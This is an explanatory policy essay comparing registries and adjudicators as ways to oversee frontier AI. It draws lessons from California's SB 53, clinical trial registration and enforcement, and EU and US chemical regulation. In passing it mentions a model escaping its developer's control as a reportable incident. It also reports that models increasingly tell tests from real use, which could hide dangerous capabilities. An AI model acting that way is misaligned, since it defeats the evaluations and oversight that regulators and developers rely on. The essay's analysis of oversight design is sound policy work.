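# Registries and adjudicators in the oversight of advanced AI

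## What registries and adjudicators do

A registry receives legally required information, records it and usually publishes it, without ruling on whether what the information describes is acceptable. An adjudicator applies a standard to a case and issues a finding with consequences, such as an approval, a refusal, an order or a fine. An office that keeps a country's register of companies is close to a pure registry, while an aviation authority that decides whether a new type of aircraft may carry passengers is an adjudicator. Governments have long used both, often on the same industry, and legislators now have to choose between them or combine them for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI).

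The United States has not yet made that choice. A 2025 California law mostly requires AI developers to disclose information. Proposals in Congress go further. Senate negotiators want the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The developer OpenAI has asked Congress to require that models pass evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A bill from the left of the Democratic party would require a federal permit for work on advanced AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

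### Frontier AI and why governments want information about it

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks; the models behind general chatbots are a familiar example. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is too loose for a statute, and legislators have used measurable criteria instead. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

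The companies know much about these models that officials do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that developers have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. Much of the relevant activity is also hidden from anyone outside the company. Once a product is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only by the developer's own staff, perhaps to write code or to help build the next model, produces none of these signals. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could even train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

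### The five steps of oversight

Oversight has five steps, whichever body performs them: creating a legal duty to file, checking the filing, publishing or withholding it, judging the filing or the company in light of it, and imposing a sanction. The law that creates the duty specifies who must report, what they must report and when. A registry in the strict sense performs the early steps and stops after publication. An adjudicator performs the last two and may rely on another office for the rest.

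The duty to file is difficult to set up. Officials can only demand papers from a company they know the law covers, and Kwon and Casper point out that for AI, only the company holds the facts that determine this, such as how much computing power went into training. Requiring companies to identify themselves would solve part of the problem.

SB 53 divides the steps among several bodies. A large developer must write a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and post it on its own website. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of the risks from models in internal use, by default every three months, and report any critical safety incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control and causing a death, within 15 days. The office must review the incident reports. The statute provides no way to verify the risk summaries,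 so regulators must accept what companies say "at face value", as Kwon and Casper put it. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. No single body is therefore the registry or the adjudicator, since the developer publishes its own framework, the emergency office holds the confidential files, and a court rules on violations.

### Ranking the acts by discretion

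The two definitions mark the ends of a scale of discretion, meaning how much an official has to decide for herself.

| Act | Question the official has to answer |
|---|---|
| Recording | Did the filing arrive, and when? |
| Completeness check | Does every required field have an entry? |
| Verification | Is the content true? |
| Rating | How good is it, on some scale? |
| Finding of violation | Did this company break this rule? |
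| Prior approval | May this product go ahead? |

A body can move along the scale without changing its name. Companies House, which keeps the British company register, reports in *Then and now* (2025) that before March 2024 it generally accepted the documents it received and registered them with limited verification. Shell companies and false addresses followed. A new statute let it query and reject filings, remove false entries and impose fines. In the first year of these powers, it queried and removed false or misleading information affecting 100,400 companies and rejected more than 10,200 suspicious applications. According to its *Registrar of Companies* guidance, one of its legal objectives is now to keep the records from giving the public a false or misleading impression, which requires more than filing documents in the order they arrive.

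Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, review every reporting company at least once every three years. They send comments when a disclosure seems deficient or inconsistent with the rules, and the company responds or amends its filing. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) states that the staff do not evaluate the merits of a transaction or guarantee that a disclosure is accurate, so an investor may still lose everything on a bad investment that was honestly described. But a company with a new offering cannot proceed until it has resolved the comments and the SEC has declared its registration statement effective, so the SEC can hold up an offering without judging its merits.

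Rating takes more judgement than either, even when no action follows from the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 developers. On commitments to share information with peers and governments, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90 per cent, while seven developers scored 25 per cent or less. Somebody had to decide that a firm promise to notify a government deserves a much higher mark than a vague one. A public office that issued the same scores would exercise real power over developers' reputations without ordering anyone to do anything.

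Prior approval is at the top of the scale because the official must forecast the risk of a product that the public has not yet used and decide how much risk is tolerable. A finding of violation concerns something that has already happened. The order is only rough, though, because some findings, such as that a company filed its report three days late, require no discretion.

Legal terms are a poor guide to whether a body is registering, approving or adjudicating. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that pesticide "registration" in the United States is really an approval based on weighing costs and benefits. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the statute on how US federal agencies must act, defines "license" to include a registration and "adjudication" to include licensing. Under these definitions, a federal office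 is adjudicating when it refuses to register a company that needs registration to trade.

### Three distinctions that are easy to blur

Judging content means assessing whether a document is true or good enough, and judging conduct means assessing what the company did. SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which is a matter of content, and large developers' failures to follow their own frameworks, which is a matter of conduct. It does not require the framework to be good. A weak framework appears to comply with the law if it covers the ten topics on the statutory list and the company describes it honestly and follows it.

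Adjudicators also differ in when they act. Some must approve a product before it goes on sale, which is called prior approval or licensing. Others use after-the-fact enforcement, which lets the product go on sale freely and punishes the firm if it has broken a rule. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses a 1937 case to explain how the United States came to require prior approval for new drugs. A firm shipped a liquid form of a common drug against strep infections after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died while inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracked down the bottles across the country. From 1938 a firm had to submit evidence of safety before it could sell a new drug, and the FDA had 60 days to refuse, which Congress extended to 180 days in 1962. Prior approval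 delays safe products as well as dangerous ones, which is a serious drawback in a fast-moving industry. Its advantage is greatest when a release cannot be undone, as with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall these models.

Whether a register is public or confidential does not determine who judges. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that developers file confidentially with the government, and contrasted this with the public database in the European Union's draft AI law of the time. A confidential register can hold trade secrets and security details that no company would willingly post, but it has far fewer readers who might notice a mistake. SB 53 uses both approaches by making frameworks public, with redactions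 that the developer has to justify, and exempting incident reports from the state's public records law.

### One filing, two bodies

Suppose a developer called Larch is about to release a model, Larch 4, and files two documents. The first is a safety framework, in which Larch commits to holding back any model that correctly answers more than half of 200 hard questions on laboratory work with pathogens, until Larch has added safeguards. The second is a report of test results, in which Larch 4 scores 31 per cent.

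A pure registry date-stamps the documents and checks that every heading has something under it. If Larch left out the number of questions, a clerk would send the form back, but nobody at the registry reads the 200 questions themselves. The registry numbers a complete filing and puts it on a website or in a locked file, and Larch releases the model on the day it had planned.

An adjudicator with a power of prior approval has to read the filing. Its examiners ask who wrote the questions, why the threshold is half rather than a quarter, whether the testers let the model search the web, and how many attempts it had. They may run the test again themselves. They then approve the request, reject it, or approve it with conditions, and Larch has to wait until they decide. An adjudicator that has only after-the-fact powers takes no action at this stage but keeps the filing as possible evidence.

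Suppose the filing is complete but wrong. Larch 4 would have scored 64 per cent with a search tool and several attempts at each question, but Larch does not know this because its testers ran the model only once, without tools. Such errors are not unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how a model performs or what risks it poses in use. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed.

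The registry accepts Larch's wrong figure because it has no ground for refusing it, and it keeps a dated record of the claim. If the register is public and the form includes how many attempts the model had, an outside researcher can see the weakness and repeat the test on the released model. If the register is confidential, the mistake probably remains uncorrected until something goes wrong. The value of a registry in a case like this therefore depends heavily on the design of the form and how many people can read the register.

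The approving body will catch the error only if its own staff test the model with tools and repeated attempts. If they only read Larch's report, they will approve Larch 4, and Larch can then tell its customers that the government has cleared the model. Such an approval is arguably worse than an unchecked entry in a register, which rests only on the company's word.

An enforcer who learns of the 64 per cent afterwards has to ask what Larch knew. SB 53 exempts a false statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, so under a rule of that kind Larch might well face no penalty for an honest mistake. If Larch had run the better test and kept quiet about it, it would not be exempt. It is also possible that the 31 per cent is accurate but the threshold of half is reckless. Checks for completeness or truth will not find that fault, so only a body with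 its own standard for frameworks can object to it.

### The basic case for each

The argument for a registry is that policymakers know too little about advanced AI models to set standards yet, but can begin with a simple, inexpensive filing requirement. Hadfield and colleagues wrote that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about these models, and that it remained unclear what the models could do. A registry would show who is building what, develop a group of officials who understand the subject, and draw attention to anyone who refuses to comply. It would also already be in place if licensing proved necessary.

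The argument for an adjudicator is that recording a dangerous model does not stop anyone from building or releasing it. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and a model can spread quickly once released. Anderljung and colleagues conclude from this that self-regulation will probably not be enough, and that governments may need to penalise companies that fall short of safety standards or to license the riskiest models. They were cautious about licensing, which they thought in 2023 could burden the systems of the day out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted registration and reporting in addition to enforcement, and Hadfield is a listed author of both papers, so the two camps disagree less than their proposals suggest.

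Much of the disagreement is about institutions rather than AI, and three tests are relevant to it. Legal exposure is how easily a company can persuade a court to block or overturn an oversight body's actions. Expertise is whether the body's staff know enough, and can see enough, to do the job the law gives them. Capture is how easily the companies under oversight, or a political faction, can steer the body away from its public purpose.

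## How clinical trial registries get results filed

ClinicalTrials.gov is the US register of studies that test treatments on people, and the largest register of its kind. The National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), runs it. The register's main purpose is to make selective reporting visible. If a company tests a drug in five trials and publishes only the two that went well, doctors will think the drug works better than it does. But if the register listed all five trials before anyone knew the results, an outsider can notice that three are missing.

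A clinical trial registry works only if people file with it. Over the past two decades, journal editors, Congress, research funders and campaigners have each tried to make them do so, using quite different methods.

### What sponsors must file, and when

The duty to file comes mainly from section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). It falls on the "responsible party", normally the sponsor, which is the organisation or person that initiates the trial. The act covers trials in which researchers assign people to a drug, biological product or medical device that the FDA regulates, provided the trial has some connection to the United States. It excludes phase 1 trials, which are small early tests mainly of safety, and small feasibility studies of devices. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, most of them outside the act, according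 to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

A sponsor must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The results are due one year after the "primary completion date", the day researchers last examined a participant for the trial's main outcome. Sponsors can obtain a certificate of delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product or its new use. They enter the results in tables. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* explains that these tables cover who the participants were, how they moved through the trial, the primary and secondary outcomes, and any adverse events.

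For ten years it was unclear which trials the act covered, so it was hard for anyone outside government to tell who was breaking it. A federal rule that took effect in January 2017 settled the question. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, point out that the rule's criteria correspond to fields on the registration form. Anyone who downloads the register can therefore work out, with few exceptions, which trials have results due and since when. The sponsor is also legally responsible for keeping its entry accurate, so it cannot excuse a late filing by saying that its dates were wrong. Frontier AI laws that rely on computing thresholds do not yet give outsiders a similar way to work out who must comply.

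### What the library checks

Staff at the National Library of Medicine review each set of results for apparent errors, gaps and inconsistencies. This review involves more discretion than a completeness check but less than verification. The reviewers will send back a table that shows 210 people finishing a trial that 200 people entered. But they cannot tell that a sponsor has reported 40 cases of a side effect when there were 60 if all the totals agree, because they see summary tables and not patients' records.

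They do not judge the science either. Greenberg Traurig notes that the reporting rules set no requirements for trial design or conduct, so a poorly designed study can have a flawless entry. This light check still seems to work fairly well on the results sponsors do file. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research that found results on the register were generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than journal articles about the same trials. The larger problem has been getting sponsors to file at all.

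### What makes sponsors file

Medical journals acted before Congress did. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group that includes the editors of several leading journals, began refusing to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. The rule is easy to enforce because an editor can decline the manuscript without having to investigate or fine anybody. It also covers researchers in countries where US law does not apply. Researchers cannot fix a missed registration later, so even careless ones have a reason to remember.

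However, the editors' rule rewards registration and does nothing to get results filed, so a sponsor loses nothing by withholding disappointing results. The rule also did not make registration universal. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials with completion dates from 2014 to 2017. Researchers had registered 64 per cent of them in advance and had put results on the register for 46 per cent.

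Congress meant the 2007 act to get missing results filed. To measure how well it worked once the 2017 rule was in force, DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole register on 16 September 2019, when it held 316,342 trials, and applied the rule's criteria to every entry. They excluded trials the rule did not cover, trials not yet due and 666 trials with a certificate of delay. That left 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had filed on time for 1,722 of them (40.9 per cent) and had filed at all for 2,686 (63.8 per cent). The median delay between completion and filing was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The share filed on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

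These figures probably overstate sponsors' compliance. DeVito and colleagues excluded trials when missing or confidential data left it uncertain whether results were due, and they counted results as filed even if the library had not finished reviewing them. They did not assess the quality of the results.

Companies did better than universities and hospitals at filing on time. After adjustment for other trial characteristics, an industry sponsor's odds of filing on time were about three times those of a sponsor that was neither a company nor a US government body. The sponsors with the most registered trials had odds almost twelve times those of the sponsors with the fewest. DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and sound internal procedures help, which is plausible because a large drug company, unlike a surgeon running a single trial, employs people to track such deadlines. On this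 evidence, a filing duty on a handful of large AI developers ought to be easier to secure than one spread over thousands of researchers. However, once a trial was overdue, an industry sponsor was more likely than others to leave it unreported.

Only 64 per cent of due trials under the US act had results on the register, even counting late filings, but the share may be far lower where there is no legal duty to report. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that were almost all outside the act. In October 2020 about 90 per cent of the universities' due trials had no results on the register. The comparison is rough, because universities tend to report less than companies do, and some of these results may have appeared in journals. It still suggests that the statute changed behaviour, even though nobody was paying fines under it.

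Funders can also put pressure on researchers, who often depend on winning further grants. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), an advocacy group, notes that the NIH can withhold money from parties that have not reported earlier studies, and that it can keep a list of them and share it with the FDA. It is hard to tell how well this threat works. Trials sponsored by the US government itself had the lowest on-time reporting rate of any group in the study by DeVito and colleagues, 31.4 per cent, so public money does not guarantee compliance.

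Outsiders have tried publicity. In February 2018 the AllTrials campaign launched a website that uses the register's data to name late sponsors, rank them and estimate the fines they could owe, according to RAPS (2018), a professional body for regulatory specialists. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science still maintains this tracker because, according to its *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The share of results filed on time levelled off within five months of the launch, so naming late sponsors did not by itself produce a steady improvement. But there is no comparison group, so nobody can say how many sponsors would have filed without the site.

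### Fines that another agency has to impose

The library that keeps the register cannot fine anyone. Chapman quotes an FDA official who, at a 2021 conference, called the arrangement unique because the NIH is responsible for the data bank while the FDA has the main power to enforce the law.

The FDA first sends the sponsor a "pre-notice", which invites it to correct the problem voluntarily. If the FDA then finds a violation, it issues and publishes a formal notice of noncompliance, and the sponsor has 30 days to act. After that, the FDA can seek a penalty for every day the violation continues. The statute set the maximum at $10,000 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig. A sponsor that remained in violation for a year after the deadline could therefore owe about $5.5 million. The NIH plays a small part by marking the violation on the trial's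 entry in the register, according to Washington University in St Louis's guidance for its researchers (WashU, 2021).

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. They found no record of fines or any other enforcement action under the 2017 rule. An FDA official told them that the agency wanted voluntary compliance without legal action and concentrated on riskier trials and repeat offenders.

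The FDA issued its first formal notice in April 2021. By July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices showed eight names and no penalties. The agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

Those ten letters are few compared with the number of missing results. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6 per cent of the trials highly likely to be under the reporting duty had no results on the register. On 30 March it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. The equivalent figure from DeVito and colleagues in 2019 was 36 per cent, but the two figures may not be comparable. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results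 to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency did not disclose what period it had examined. If the new count includes many older trials, late sponsors have had longer to catch up. The 29.6 per cent figure also does not show how many of the other sponsors met the deadline.

UAEM petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and to impose penalties. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to the first request and refused the second, citing its discretion. UAEM describes the formal notices as highly successful in producing compliance, and the FDA's list shows a response letter for all six parties that received a notice between 2021 and 2024. This supports the FDA's caution, since a fine would be unnecessary if a notice is enough. But sponsors can see that the FDA sends only about two formal notices a year while thousands of trials are overdue, so a sponsor that ignores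 the deadline can reasonably expect no more than a reminder.

The library that keeps the register thus depends on the FDA's priorities. The FDA's main work, partly funded by the companies it reviews, is judging whether products are safe and effective, and an overdue table about an abandoned drug will seldom look urgent beside that. California's SB 53 likewise has one body receive filings and another enforce the rules. This division of labour may not fully explain the FDA's reluctance to enforce. The FDA already had the legal power to act and could read the register, and a library with the power to fine might have been just as reluctant to use it. The American arrangement lacks any duty on the enforcer to act, or to explain in each case why it has not.

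### What the filings revealed

A dated entry is useful even before the results arrive, because it records what the researchers said they would measure. Every trial is supposed to have a primary outcome, the measure that determines whether it counts as a success or a failure. Researchers usually measure many other outcomes too. At the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, a drug with no effect tested on 20 independent outcomes has a 64 per cent chance of showing a significant difference on at least one of them. Researchers who can choose their primary outcome after seeing the results can therefore often report a success even when the drug doesn't work.

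Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked for the effect of removing researchers' freedom to choose which outcome to emphasise. They collected 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8 per cent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so researchers might have claimed a positive result for them if they had been free to pick the outcome.

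Kaplan and Irvin tested some other explanations for the drop. The later trials compared treatments with placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons do not seem to account for it. Suppression of bad results is also an unlikely cause, since it would have had the opposite effect. But they say they cannot show causation. Registration began at the same time for every trial in the sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the data equally well. For example, ordinary cardiac care had improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials.

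The study's tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Those researchers registered before they published but well after they started, so registration cannot have fixed their plans from the outset. The study is suggestive evidence that declaring outcomes in advance restrains researchers, but it provides little evidence about the 2007 duty to file results, which most of these trials predate.

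Registration also restrains researchers only if somebody compares the entry with the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They took the outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began, or from the register if there was none, and looked for each one in the article. Each trial took one to seven hours to check. The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial.

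All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, reporting guidelines that let researchers change their outcomes if they disclose the change and give reasons. Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter for each. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average wait of 150 days. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if the main results stayed the same.

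The editors' objections were partly fair. Goldacre and colleagues counted every discrepancy, including those in minor secondary outcomes, and deliberately did not assess whether any of them misled doctors. But the editors' replies also show the limits of journals as enforcers. A journal can quickly check for a registration number and refuse an unregistered trial, but holding authors to what they registered takes hours of skilled reading and may embarrass the journal. These editors were mostly unwilling to do it even when volunteers had already done the reading.

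### A listing that looks like approval

Some businesses have registered studies for the wrong reasons. In 2017 the bioethicist Leigh Turner described how US businesses selling unproven stem-cell treatments had listed "pay-to-participate" studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, in which patients paid for the treatment being tested. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the site, had not examined or endorsed these treatments, but a patient searching for help can take a listing on a government website as a sign that the government has.

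Charging patients to take part in a trial does not prove that the trial is a sham. When asked whether charging is acceptable, King (2021) answers "It depends" in *Paying to participate?*. But payment blurs the line between an experiment and a service, and *Current and emerging global themes in the bioethics of regenerative medicine* observes that people value a thing differently once they have paid for it. The practice extends beyond a few eccentric clinics. *Clinical use of autologous cell-based therapies in an evolving regulatory landscape* surveyed patients who had received treatments made from their own cells. In that survey, 41 people reported paying to take part in a trial, and 21 of them had no reimbursement. The paper presumes that many of the clinicians involved ran trials mainly to satisfy regulators.

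ClinicalTrials.gov carries disclaimers that a listing does not mean the government has evaluated the study and that the sponsor is responsible for its safety and scientific validity. The disclaimers are accurate, but they help only patients who read them, and a clinic that advertises its registration has no reason to repeat them. An AI developer that had filed a safety framework could similarly tell customers that its model is "registered with the government". To keep doubtful studies off the site, the library would have to decide which ones are genuine research, and it would then be approving trials as well as recording them.

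## How chemical registries check filings and decide on risk

Staff at the US clinical trial register send back a results table if its totals do not add up, but they do not judge the study itself. Chemical regulators have to go beyond such checks, because a file on a substance is of limited use unless somebody eventually decides whether the substance is safe enough to sell. In the European Union, companies file with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) under REACH, the 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. In the United States, they file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA).

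REACH lets a company sell a substance once officials have checked that its file is complete. They judge the risk later, and only for a small share of substances. TSCA, by contrast, has since 2016 required the EPA to judge the risk of every new chemical before anyone sells it.

### What a REACH registration number means

The basic rule of REACH is "no data, no market". In BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*, a German environment ministry official traces the regulation to a 2001 European policy paper, which reported a general lack of knowledge about the chemicals already in use. To fill that gap, REACH requires anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it, with more data required for larger volumes. According to ECHA guidance, companies must collect or generate the data, use them to assess the risks, and work out how to control those risks. Companies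 remain responsible for managing the risks.

Each registration file, called a dossier, then goes through a completeness check. At first, software did nearly all of this work. By March 2011, ECHA had granted registration numbers to 20,175 (97 per cent) of the 20,723 dossiers that companies submitted by the first deadline (ECHA, 2011). But software can only check that a field contains text, not whether the text answers the question. *Updated completeness check* (Sanchez Saez, 2015) explains that experience from two registration deadlines led ECHA to revise the check and add manual verification.

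Staff now read the parts of a dossier that software cannot check. For example, a company may leave out a test if it justifies the omission, and staff can see whether the text in the justification box is really a justification. In the first results, reproduced in CIRS's *ECHA Delivers the First Results of Enhanced Completeness Check* (2017), ECHA sent back 329 dossiers, 20 per cent of those its staff had verified. It asked for better information on the substance's identity in 180 and better justifications for missing data in 136. Companies corrected 95 per cent of the returned dossiers at the second attempt.

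This is a good but modest result for an inexpensive check. ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) makes clear that staff do not assess the quality of the information, so a dossier can pass with a poorly designed study or a weak excuse for leaving one out. A company may also start making or importing the substance three weeks after it files, unless ECHA objects. A registration number therefore means that ECHA has a complete file, even if nobody at the agency has judged whether the substance is safe.

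### From a complete dossier to a ruling on risk

Judgement comes in later stages, and different bodies make the decisions.

| Stage | Question | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Is every required item there? | ECHA | Registration number or rejection |
| Compliance check | Does the content meet the data requirements? | ECHA, with the agreement of member states | Demand for more data |
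| Substance evaluation | Is a suspected risk real? | A national authority assesses; ECHA issues data demands agreed with member states | More tests, or a proposal for further action |
| Restriction | Does the risk call for limits across the EU? | European Commission, after a vote by member states | Limit or ban |
| Authorisation | May this company keep using this substance for this purpose? | European Commission, after a vote by member states | Permission or refusal |

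The compliance check is the first substantive review. ECHA's scientists look at, for example, whether a study was suitable or whether a company had good grounds for borrowing data from a similar substance. This takes far more work than a completeness check, so the law originally required ECHA to check only 5 per cent of dossiers. CIRS's *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers* reports that ECHA had checked more than 2,700 dossiers and was planning to check more.

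In 2016 ECHA carried out 183 new compliance checks and sent 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). ECHA's director at the time, Geert Dancet, acknowledged in IEMA's *Data gaps found in majority of chemical registrations* that crucial data were missing for most of the substances the agency had checked. These figures overstate how common missing data are across the whole register, because ECHA mostly checks dossiers it already suspects are incomplete.

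A review by two German authorities, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency, largely avoids this bias. Staff systematically screened dossiers for substances that companies make or import in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. They could confirm only about a third as compliant. About another third clearly failed at least one requirement, and the rest needed closer study. BfR staff also wrote advice for companies on improving their data (Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017), in *REACH Compliance Project*). A later study for the German Environment Agency (2020) still concluded that a relevant part of the dossiers did not meet the requirements. When data are missing, officials cannot determine whether a substance is dangerous.

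After the German results, campaigners pressed the authorities to enforce the law more strictly, according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*. In 2020 the European Commission raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5 to 20 per cent. The deadline for these checks was the end of 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes a year and is the end of 2027 for the rest. Most dossiers can still go without a detailed check, but companies cannot know in advance which ones ECHA will choose.

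A company can lose its registration more directly for leaving a field blank than for submitting a worthless study. If ECHA rechecks an old dossier, finds it incomplete and does not receive the missing information in time, the registration becomes invalid and the company loses market access, according to AgroPages' *ECHA to review completeness of registrations*. But ECHA has no legal mandate to revoke market access on the basis of a compliance check, according to CIRS. If a company ignores a demand for better data, national authorities have to enforce it. This difference gives a careless company a reason to submit something that only looks like an answer.

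In a substance evaluation, a national authority investigates one substance that has raised a specific concern. It can look across all the companies that registered the substance and seek tests beyond the standard list. A ban requires a separate restriction proposal from a member state or ECHA. Two expert committees at ECHA then give opinions on the risk and on the costs and benefits, and the Commission decides, with member states voting.

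Authorisation puts the burden on the company. After the cut-off date for a substance of very high concern on the authorisation list, companies must stop using it unless the Commission permits a particular use. This is the only stage where REACH resembles a licensing system, and it covers few substances. Restrictions are also uncommon. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counts 11 adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages. By comparison, companies registered 3,483 substances by the first deadline alone.

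The Commission had planned to strengthen several of these stages. According to Bloominglobal's *Detailed Explanation of the EU REACH 2.0 Revision* (2025), the plans would have limited registrations to ten years and let ECHA revoke them if, for example, registrants failed to update them. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a draft in September 2025. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the responsible commissioner announced on 27 April 2026 that there would be no proposal. The Commission now plans to simplify REACH through implementing measures and to enforce the existing rules more strictly against imports.

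Imports are a serious weakness. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) describes a project in which inspectors carried out 2,603 controls in 29 countries and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Checks on dossier quality cannot help when a company has not filed a dossier.

### New chemicals under the 1976 American law

TSCA treated old and new chemicals differently from the start. The EPA compiled an inventory of about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce, and companies could keep selling these without showing that they were safe. A chemical not on the inventory counted as new, and its maker had to send the EPA a "premanufacture notice" at least 90 days before production began. If the EPA took no action within the review period, the company could start production.

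A company could therefore go ahead if the EPA did not respond. The law also did not require a company to test a new chemical before sending the notice. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could order tests, but it generally had to show first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without test data, or that people would be substantially exposed to it.

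EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* records 40,151 premanufacture notices since 1979. The agency issued 1,729 consent orders, which set conditions on making or using a chemical, and companies withdrew 2,082 notices in the face of regulatory action, together less than a tenth of the total. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that in about 80 per cent of cases the agency "dropped" the chemical from further review and let it go to market.

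Agency chemists screened the notices and often estimated toxicity from a chemical's structure, so many of the dropped cases were probably harmless. But the agency did not have to record a finding of safety, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a chemical had satisfied the reviewers or they had known too little to object. REACH also lets a company proceed by default, but only after it has filed the data.

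### The asbestos ban that failed

The EPA's power over existing chemicals was even weaker in practice, as its attempt to ban asbestos showed. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the agency issued a rule to phase out most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer and lung disease. It estimated that the rule would save at least 148 lives over 13 years and cost several hundred million dollars. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down most of the ban.

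The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. They objected mainly on the basis of a clause that required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of giving adequate protection. The agency had compared a ban with doing nothing, and the court ruled that it should also have evaluated the options in between, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. The judges also faulted the agency for not properly assessing the dangers of substitutes, for example in car brakes, and objected to the cost of some of the bans, which they put at $30 million to $40 million per life saved.

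These demands had some justification, since a bad substitute for asbestos brakes could also kill people. But comparing every option for every product took a huge amount of analysis, and the EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under this part of the law for the next quarter century. The agency had struggled to meet the demands even with decades of evidence on asbestos, so its prospects of banning a less familiar chemical looked poor.

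Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. In 2024 the EPA issued a new rule phasing out several uses of chrysotile asbestos, the common commercial form, as Prero, Culleen and colleagues describe in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*. Opponents challenged the rule in the same court, which heard argument in June 2026.

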